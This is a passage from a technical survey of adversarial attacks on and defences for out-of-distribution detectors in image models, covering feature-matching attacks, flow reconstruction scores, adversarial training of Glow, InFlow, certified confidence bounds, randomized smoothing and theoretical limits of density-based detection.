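After each step, the attack projected the image back to within a fixed L2 distance of the original outlier. The starting images were a chest X-ray, a CT scan of a lung and random noise. In most cases, the average difference between the features of the altered outlier and those of the photograph was less than 0.1 per cent of the largest feature value. One altered X-ray had nearly the same features as a picture of Santa Claus.

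The changes to the two medical images were small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their budget of 5, spread evenly, allows a change of about 3 steps out of 255 per value, so the X-ray is still recognisable as an X-ray. Noise needed a budget of 20, or about 13 steps per value.

The attack has a simple explanation for a single linear layer, z = Wx. If W maps 150,528 values to 512, there are at least 150,016 independent directions η with Wη = 0, and moving the image along any of them leaves the features unchanged. Deep networks are not linear, but they discard information in a similar way, and gradient descent finds changes to the image that produce the desired features. A detector that receives only the features cannot recover the information the encoder discarded, whether it uses a diffusion model, a Gaussian or stored neighbours.

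If the match is imperfect, a detector can still do better than chance. One based on the classifier's highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.643 on the X-rays and 0.633 on the CT scans, compared with 0.500 on noise. The attacker can avoid this by matching the detector's score directly, which gave an AUROC of 0.500 against the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10.

JEM, a classifier trained so that it also defines a density over images, was harder to attack in this way than the other models. When Liang and colleagues started from noise, many of the results came to look like CIFAR-10 images, for which a normal score is reasonable. When they started from a colour spiral, they got strange images that belonged to none of the ten classes. JEM's likelihood separated these from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.559, only slightly better than guessing.

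Järve and colleagues did not test their detector against such an attack, but it is probably vulnerable because it uses the same type of encoder. Like many researchers, they downloaded their trained encoders from a public repository. An attacker can download the same files and match features without access to the density model.

### Reconstruction error

Liang and colleagues argue that their attack does not affect detectors that score by reconstruction error. If an outlier has exactly the same code as a photograph, an autoencoder reconstructs the photograph, which differs so much from the outlier that the outlier is easy to detect.

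They did not test this argument, which covers only one attack. An attacker who knows that the detector measures reconstruction error will minimise that error instead of matching codes. Even without gradients, Yoon and colleagues got almost every face past an autoencoder by changing the colours of the image.

The argument is more useful as a reason to combine the two tests. A deterministic decoder produces one image per code, so an outlier with the exact code of a photograph can have zero error only if it equals the photograph's reconstruction. A detector that requires both a normal code and a small error would therefore reject the X-ray. However, the protection depends on how strict the thresholds are. Inliers do not reconstruct perfectly, so the detector has to tolerate some error, and smooth outliers may fall within that tolerance.

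Osada and colleagues apply reconstruction to flows, which should return every image unchanged. In practice, rounding errors grow large for some inputs, as Behrmann and colleagues had found, and Osada and colleagues use this error as the score:

R(x) = ‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖

They amplify it with a penalty, shifting the latent vector z by λ((‖z‖ − √d)/√d)² before inverting the flow. Here d is the number of pixel values and λ is 50 or 100. The shift is close to zero for inliers, whose latent vectors have lengths near √d. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over eleven sets of outliers and attacked images was 0.963.

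The attacked images were photographs altered to fool a classifier, not the detector. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack might evade their method. An attacker could start by tuning the length of the latent vector to √d, which turns the penalty off. This would matter most for their model of TinyImageNet, where the AUROC on faces was 0.956 with the penalty and 0.467 without it. The rounding error that remains has no useful gradient, so the attacker would need a random search or a smooth substitute to reduce it further.

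## Training for robustness and proving limits on attacks

A defender can also keep the likelihood as the score and train the model so that small changes to an image affect that score less. Pope and colleagues did this with Glow. After ordinary training, Glow's scores collapse under PGD attacks.

### Training flows on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the training images the highest average log-likelihood. Adversarial training looks for the weights that do best on the worst version of each image within the budget:

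maximise over θ the average of min log p_θ(x + δ), where no entry of δ exceeds ε

Each training step has two parts:

1. Run 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 on the training images, lowering their likelihood under the current model.
2. Update the model to raise the likelihood of the batch.

Adversarial training uses batches of only attacked images, while hybrid training, which Pope and colleagues introduced, leaves half of each batch unaltered. The table shows the average NLL in bits per dimension after a new attack of 32 steps (CIFAR-10) or 40 steps (LSUN bedrooms).

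| ε | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, hybrid | Bedrooms, adversarial | Bedrooms, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 32 | – | – | 7.7 | 8.1 |

Both methods prevent the collapse. The bedroom scores rise only moderately, even at four times the training budget. The attack is adaptive because it targets the defended score.

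Pope and colleagues prefer hybrid training because it adds only 0.2 bits to the score on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1.3 for adversarial training. But for a detector, the change under attack matters more than the starting level. Moving each pixel value by at most one step raises the hybrid model's score by 1.1 bits on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on bedrooms, but raises the adversarially trained model's score by only 0.2 and 0.1. An operator who sets the threshold using unaltered inliers would therefore probably still get many false alarms from the hybrid model. Pope and colleagues do not report how many attacked images would cross a threshold.

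A possible explanation is that an ideal hybrid model would learn an equal mixture of two densities, one for unaltered images and one for attacked images. Halving a density lowers the log-likelihood by one bit per image, or 0.0003 bits per dimension. The model can therefore keep a narrow peak around unaltered images and add a wide, low region for attacked ones. It then scores well on both halves of the batch, but a small perturbation still moves an image off the peak.

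### The effect on a Gaussian

For a Gaussian with the same variance σ² in all n directions, Pope and colleagues worked out the effect of adversarial training exactly. The strongest attack moves each image straight away from the mean. Refitting the Gaussian to the attacked images leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by 1 + α, where

α = 2ε·E‖u‖/n + ε²/n

Here u is a standard Gaussian vector, whose length is close to √n, and ε is measured in standard deviations. If each round perturbs the previous round's images, the factor after m rounds is V = (1 + α)ᵐ. If every round starts from the original images, the factor stays at 1 + α.

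Multiplying a Gaussian's variance by V flattens it, so the same perturbation lowers the log-likelihood by only 1/V as much, but unaltered images lose ½(ln V + 1/V − 1) nats per dimension. Doubling the variance halves the damage from an attack, with a loss of 0.14 bits per dimension on unaltered images. Quadrupling it cuts the damage to a quarter, with a loss of 0.46 bits. Pope and colleagues also proved that enough rounds will keep the damage below any chosen limit with high probability.

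This guarantee covers only the score, not the detector's decisions. A Gaussian with the same variance in every dimension ranks images by their distance from the mean, whatever its width. If the operator resets the threshold to reject the same 5 per cent of inliers, the retrained detector accepts the same inputs as before, so the same attacks still work.

Adversarial training fails in another way against a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Refitting the model to the shifted images moves the mean by that pattern but leaves the variances unchanged, so the attacker can add the pattern again with the same effect. Pope and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not defend against universal attacks. Their argument assumes that training only adds the pattern. Adding it to half of the images and subtracting it from the rest would keep the mean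 in place and increase the variance in that direction.

### Retraining can let outliers in

The attacks in the table all lower the likelihood of inliers. A wider density could make attacks that raise the likelihood of outliers easier, because it moves probability from inliers to other inputs.

For example, in the two-pixel Gaussian used earlier, the strongest likelihood-lowering attack with a budget of 8 steps, or about 0.13 standard deviations per pixel, always enlarges the difference between neighbouring pixels. Refitting the Gaussian to the attacked pairs raises the variance of the difference from 0.02 to about 0.093 and leaves the variance of the sum unchanged.

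The table compares a flat grey image plus noise of standard deviation 0.3 (about 19 steps) with an average inlier. The loss is measured from the peak of each density, and a larger loss makes an image look more anomalous.

| Image | Loss before retraining, nats per pair | Loss after retraining | Change in log-likelihood, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inlier | 1.00 | 0.61 | −0.27 |
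| Grey image with noise | 2.27 | 0.51 | +0.72 |

Before retraining, the detector easily rejects the noisy image. After retraining, it scores the image as more normal than an average inlier, even without an attack. The model has learned to accept fine noise because the attacked inliers it was retrained on contain it.

It is unknown whether this happens in a deep flow, because Pope and colleagues ran likelihood-raising attacks only on normally trained models. In their supplement, images generated by an adversarially trained Glow scored about as badly under a normally trained Glow as images attacked with the budget used in training. The robust model had therefore moved much of its probability onto perturbed images. Pope and colleagues did not test whether retraining changes the high likelihood of natural outliers such as house numbers.

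### InFlow's switch

Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, add what they call an attention mechanism to a flow similar to RealNVP. It is a switch c(x) that is either 1 or 0, and it multiplies the log scale s and shift t in every coupling layer:

v₂ = u₂ · exp(c(x) · s(u₁)) + c(x) · t(u₁)

Here u₁ is the part that the layer leaves unchanged and u₂ the part that it transforms. With c = 1 the flow works normally. With c = 0 every layer returns its input, so the score is simply the density of the raw pixel values under a standard Gaussian, which is much lower than the score of a typical inlier. Detection works as follows:

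1. Reduce 250 known inliers and a batch of 50 test images to 32 features each with an encoder network.
2. Measure the difference between the two groups with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between groups.
3. Shuffle the images between the groups 100 times to see how often chance alone gives a larger difference.
4. If this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles, set c = 0 for the batch. Otherwise set c = 1.
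5. Compute the likelihood and compare it with a fixed threshold.

With CIFAR-10 as inliers, InFlow had an AUROC of 1 on SVHN, CelebA and MNIST, but only 0.556 on TinyImageNet. Kumar and colleagues attribute this failure to overlapping classes and the loss of detail when they shrank the images. Detection depends mostly on the switch, since an outlier that gets c = 1 receives an ordinary flow likelihood, with all its biases. The switch also applies to a whole batch, so an attacker might hide an outlier among inliers, as with the typicality test.

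Kumar and colleagues describe InFlow as robust to adversarial attacks, but none of their attacks targeted the detector. They altered frames from three Atari games to make a game-playing agent choose bad moves, then tested whether InFlow detected the alterations. Its AUROC was between 0.88 and 1.00 for Breakout and Enduro, but no higher than 0.654 for RoadRunner.

An adaptive attacker would try to keep the switch at 1. The switch has no useful gradient, but the MMD and the encoder do. Liang and colleagues matched 512 features to give an X-ray the features of a photograph, and matching 32 should be easier. False alarms may be even easier to cause. Changing the brightness or contrast of CIFAR-10 photographs gave an AUROC of 1.0 even at the mildest of five settings, so InFlow treated recognisable inliers as outliers.

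### A bound on confidence far from the data

Unlike an experiment, a proof can rule out every attack within stated limits. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, proved such a limit for a classifier's confidence. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), combines an ordinary neural network with two simple densities: p_in for inliers and p_out for other images. With M classes and equal weight on the two densities, the probability of class y is

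p(y | x) = [p_net(y | x) · p_in(x) + (1/M) · p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)]

The class probabilities come mostly from the network when p_in is much larger than p_out. When p_out is much larger, every class gets a probability of about 1/M, so the operator can tell that the model does not recognise the input.

Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians, fitted directly to pixels. Training forces every Gaussian in p_out to be at least twice as wide as the widest in p_in, so p_in falls off faster with distance. If each density were a single one-dimensional Gaussian centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 for p_in and 2 for p_out, the ratio p_in/p_out would be 2·exp(−3x²/8). At x = 4 the ratio is 0.005, so with ten classes no class can receive a probability above 10.4 per cent, however confident the network is.

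The same idea gives a bound for a whole ball of radius R around an image. No point in the ball is more than R closer to the centres of p_in than the image is, or more than R further from the centres of p_out. Inserting these extreme distances gives an upper bound on the ratio, and therefore on the confidence.

Meinke and Hein applied this to 200 images of uniform noise. For each image, they found the largest surrounding ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/M, or 11 per cent for ten classes. None of the balls contained a training or test image. They then used PGD, with 500 steps and 50 random starts, to look for confident predictions inside the balls. On CIFAR-10, the attack pushed all 200 images past the median inlier score for seven of the nine other detectors. It never succeeded against CCU, whose AUROC is provably at least 0.947 on these images. CCU raised the classification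 error slightly, from 5.6 to 5.8 per cent.

Liang and colleagues broke nine detection methods but not CCU, though they report the CCU result in one sentence without figures. They explain that CCU's densities work on pixels and do not reduce the number of dimensions, so an attack has no compressed features to match. Keeping all the dimensions is not enough by itself, because Glow also keeps them and Liang and colleagues broke it. CCU's densities also decline at a known rate with distance, whereas the likelihood of a deep flow such as Glow can rise in unexpected places.

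Meinke and Hein chose Gaussian mixtures because they saw no direct way to control the likelihood of a VAE or flow far from the data. Their guarantee therefore does not extend to deep generative models, and it is of little use for outliers close to the inliers in pixel space. CCU detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.982, but this was measured on ordinary images. Liang and colleagues add that Gaussian mixtures are hard to fit to high-dimensional data such as medical images.

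### Smoothing a score with noise

Randomized smoothing can bound the change in almost any score without looking inside the model. The detector adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, scores each copy and takes the median. Suppose an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance r. The noisy copies of the old and new images overlap, so an event with probability p for one set can have a probability of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) for the other, where Φ is the Gaussian's cumulative distribution. The new median must therefore lie between two percentiles of the old scores:

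Φ(−r/σ) ≤ percentile of the new median ≤ Φ(r/σ)

For r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 84th percentile of an outlier's noisy scores is on the "reject" side of the threshold, no change of length σ can get it accepted.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use the median in a detector called ROSS. It scores 25 noisy copies and also measures how much the scores vary, because outliers tend to have less stable scores. With higher scores meaning more normal, the final score is

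S = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/σ_med)

S_med is the median, σ_med is the median absolute deviation, λ is 0.05, and S₉₅ is the value that 95 per cent of inliers exceed. The stability bonus, λ/σ_med, applies only above S₉₅. At a threshold of S₉₅, the decision depends on the median alone, so a bound on the median would also bound the decision. At a higher threshold, a bound on the median would not bound the decision, because the bonus has no upper limit and an attacker could aim for very stable scores.

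Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS with PGD in both directions. One of their base scores, fDBD, estimates how far an image's features are from a classifier's decision boundaries. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and a budget of 8 steps, ROSS raised fDBD's AUROC from 0.179 to 0.588 when the attack raised outliers' scores, and from 0.355 to 0.591 when it lowered inliers' scores. Despite these large gains, both results are still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

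The main attacks targeted the base score, not ROSS. An adaptive attack that averaged gradients over the noise was weaker, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. Stoica and colleagues argue that averaged gradients are too imprecise at this noise level. But a well-tuned attack on the true score should do at least as well as one on a substitute, so the adaptive attack may have been poorly optimised.

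They calculate no certified bound, and the formula above would give only a weak guarantee at the noise level they used, σ = 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by less than half a step out of 255. Moving every value by 8 steps gives a length of 1.74, or 17 times σ, and the formula then allows percentiles from practically 0 to 100. More noise would make the bound useful for larger changes but worsen detection. With another base score, the AUROC on unattacked images fell from 0.847 to 0.588 when they raised the noise from 0.1 to 0.25.

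These experiments use only base scores from classifiers. The bound would also hold for a flow's log-likelihood, but smoothing may not make that score more stable. For a Gaussian model, averaging the log-likelihood over noise subtracts the same constant from every image's score, so an attacker gains as much from each change to an image as without smoothing. Taking the median instead has almost the same effect in high dimensions. The percentile bound still holds, but the percentiles are too far apart for it to be useful.

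### A small budget does not cover contrast

A guarantee for small perturbations covers only small changes in contrast. Fading an image towards mid-grey by a fraction f moves a white pixel by 127f steps, so an L-infinity guarantee of 8 steps covers fading by about 6 per cent. Halving the contrast moves the pixel by 64 steps. An L2 guarantee of 0.1 covers even less fading, about 0.7 per cent, because removing all contrast from a CIFAR-10 image with average variation changes it by an L2 distance of 13.7.

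Robustness to one set of changes may not carry over to a set with a different shape. Meinke and Hein trained ACET, a classifier that learns to give low confidence to attacked outliers, on uniform noise with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. They then attacked it inside the balls they had certified for CCU, which also surround uniform noise but use a distance based on the inliers' covariance. The attack succeeded on 64.5 per cent of images for CIFAR-10 and 95.5 per cent for SVHN. They attribute this to the two sets of allowed changes barely overlapping.

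A defence against contrast attacks needs a guarantee that specifically covers contrast changes. Chauhan and colleagues' stretching step nearly provides one for uniform changes, except for the effects of clipping and rounding, but it does not protect against pixel-level attacks.

### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Density depends on the choice of coordinates, which led Järve and colleagues to try learned features. For the same reason, even a perfect density model comes with no general guarantee of detecting outliers. Suppose that every pixel value is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that all images have the same density. Squaring each value loses no information, but it squeezes dark values together and spreads bright ones apart, so the density at an original value x becomes 1/(2x). An image whose pixels were all originally 0.1 now has a higher density than one whose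 pixels were all originally 0.9. The difference is 3.17 bits per dimension, about three times the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that such recoding can produce almost any ranking. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible recoding in which the density of each input equals s(x). Their construction changes only the last coordinate:

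z_D = ∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, from t = 0 to x_D

This recoding stretches the coordinate where the density is higher than the target and squeezes it where the density is lower. A different recoding makes every density equal, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can separate outliers from other inputs.

Fixing the overall distribution does not help either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh can swap the densities of any inlier and outlier while leaving the distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, unchanged. They first map the distribution to a uniform one, then rotate a small region around the midpoint of the two points. The rotation is a half-turn at the points' distance from the midpoint, so the two points trade places, and it shrinks to zero at the edge of the region. Reversing the first map restores the original distribution. Even if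 latent vectors are Gaussian, unusual images therefore need not have unusual latent vectors.

The proofs assume continuous inputs and a density that is positive everywhere on a convex space. Le Lan and Dinh also adopt the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, the choice of encoding should not affect which inputs count as outliers. A defender can reject this principle and argue that pixels are a sensible encoding. The theorem does not supply an attack on a fixed detector, because the attacker normally chooses the image and not the encoding. But it removes the general argument that low density must mean "outlier", so anyone who makes that claim has to explain why density in the chosen encoding matches what people mean by an outlier.

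A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because recoding multiplies both by the same factor. This holds for the background ratio of Ren and colleagues, and for the ratio inside CCU if the densities are exact. Both still rely on a guess about the outliers. Models that assign probabilities to discrete pixel values, such as PixelCNN++, are also unaffected by invertible recoding, though their results still depend on the choice of brightness steps.

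### No test works for every kind of outlier

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reached a related result. As Le Lan and Dinh summarise it, no test can tell a given distribution from an unspecified outlier distribution better than chance. For example, suppose a test rejects 5 per cent of inliers. If the "outliers" are distributed like the inliers that the test accepts, it catches none of them. Another test might catch some, but it would miss any "outliers" distributed like the inliers it accepts.

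These outliers look exactly like inliers, so arguably they are not outliers at all. Zhang and colleagues, like Kamkari and colleagues, assume that no outlier could occur as an inlier. On that assumption, a perfect model would separate the two completely, so they attribute the high likelihood of images of house numbers to errors in the model.

Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of the assumption. They point out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 makes its density positive everywhere, including on SVHN. This matters little in practice. Suppose a house number differs from the nearest possible CIFAR-10 photograph by a typical 20 steps per pixel value, and the noise has a standard deviation of one step. The log-density at the house number is then about 200 nats (289 bits) per dimension lower than at the photograph. Unlike Glow, a perfect model of the noisy photographs would easily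 reject the house number.
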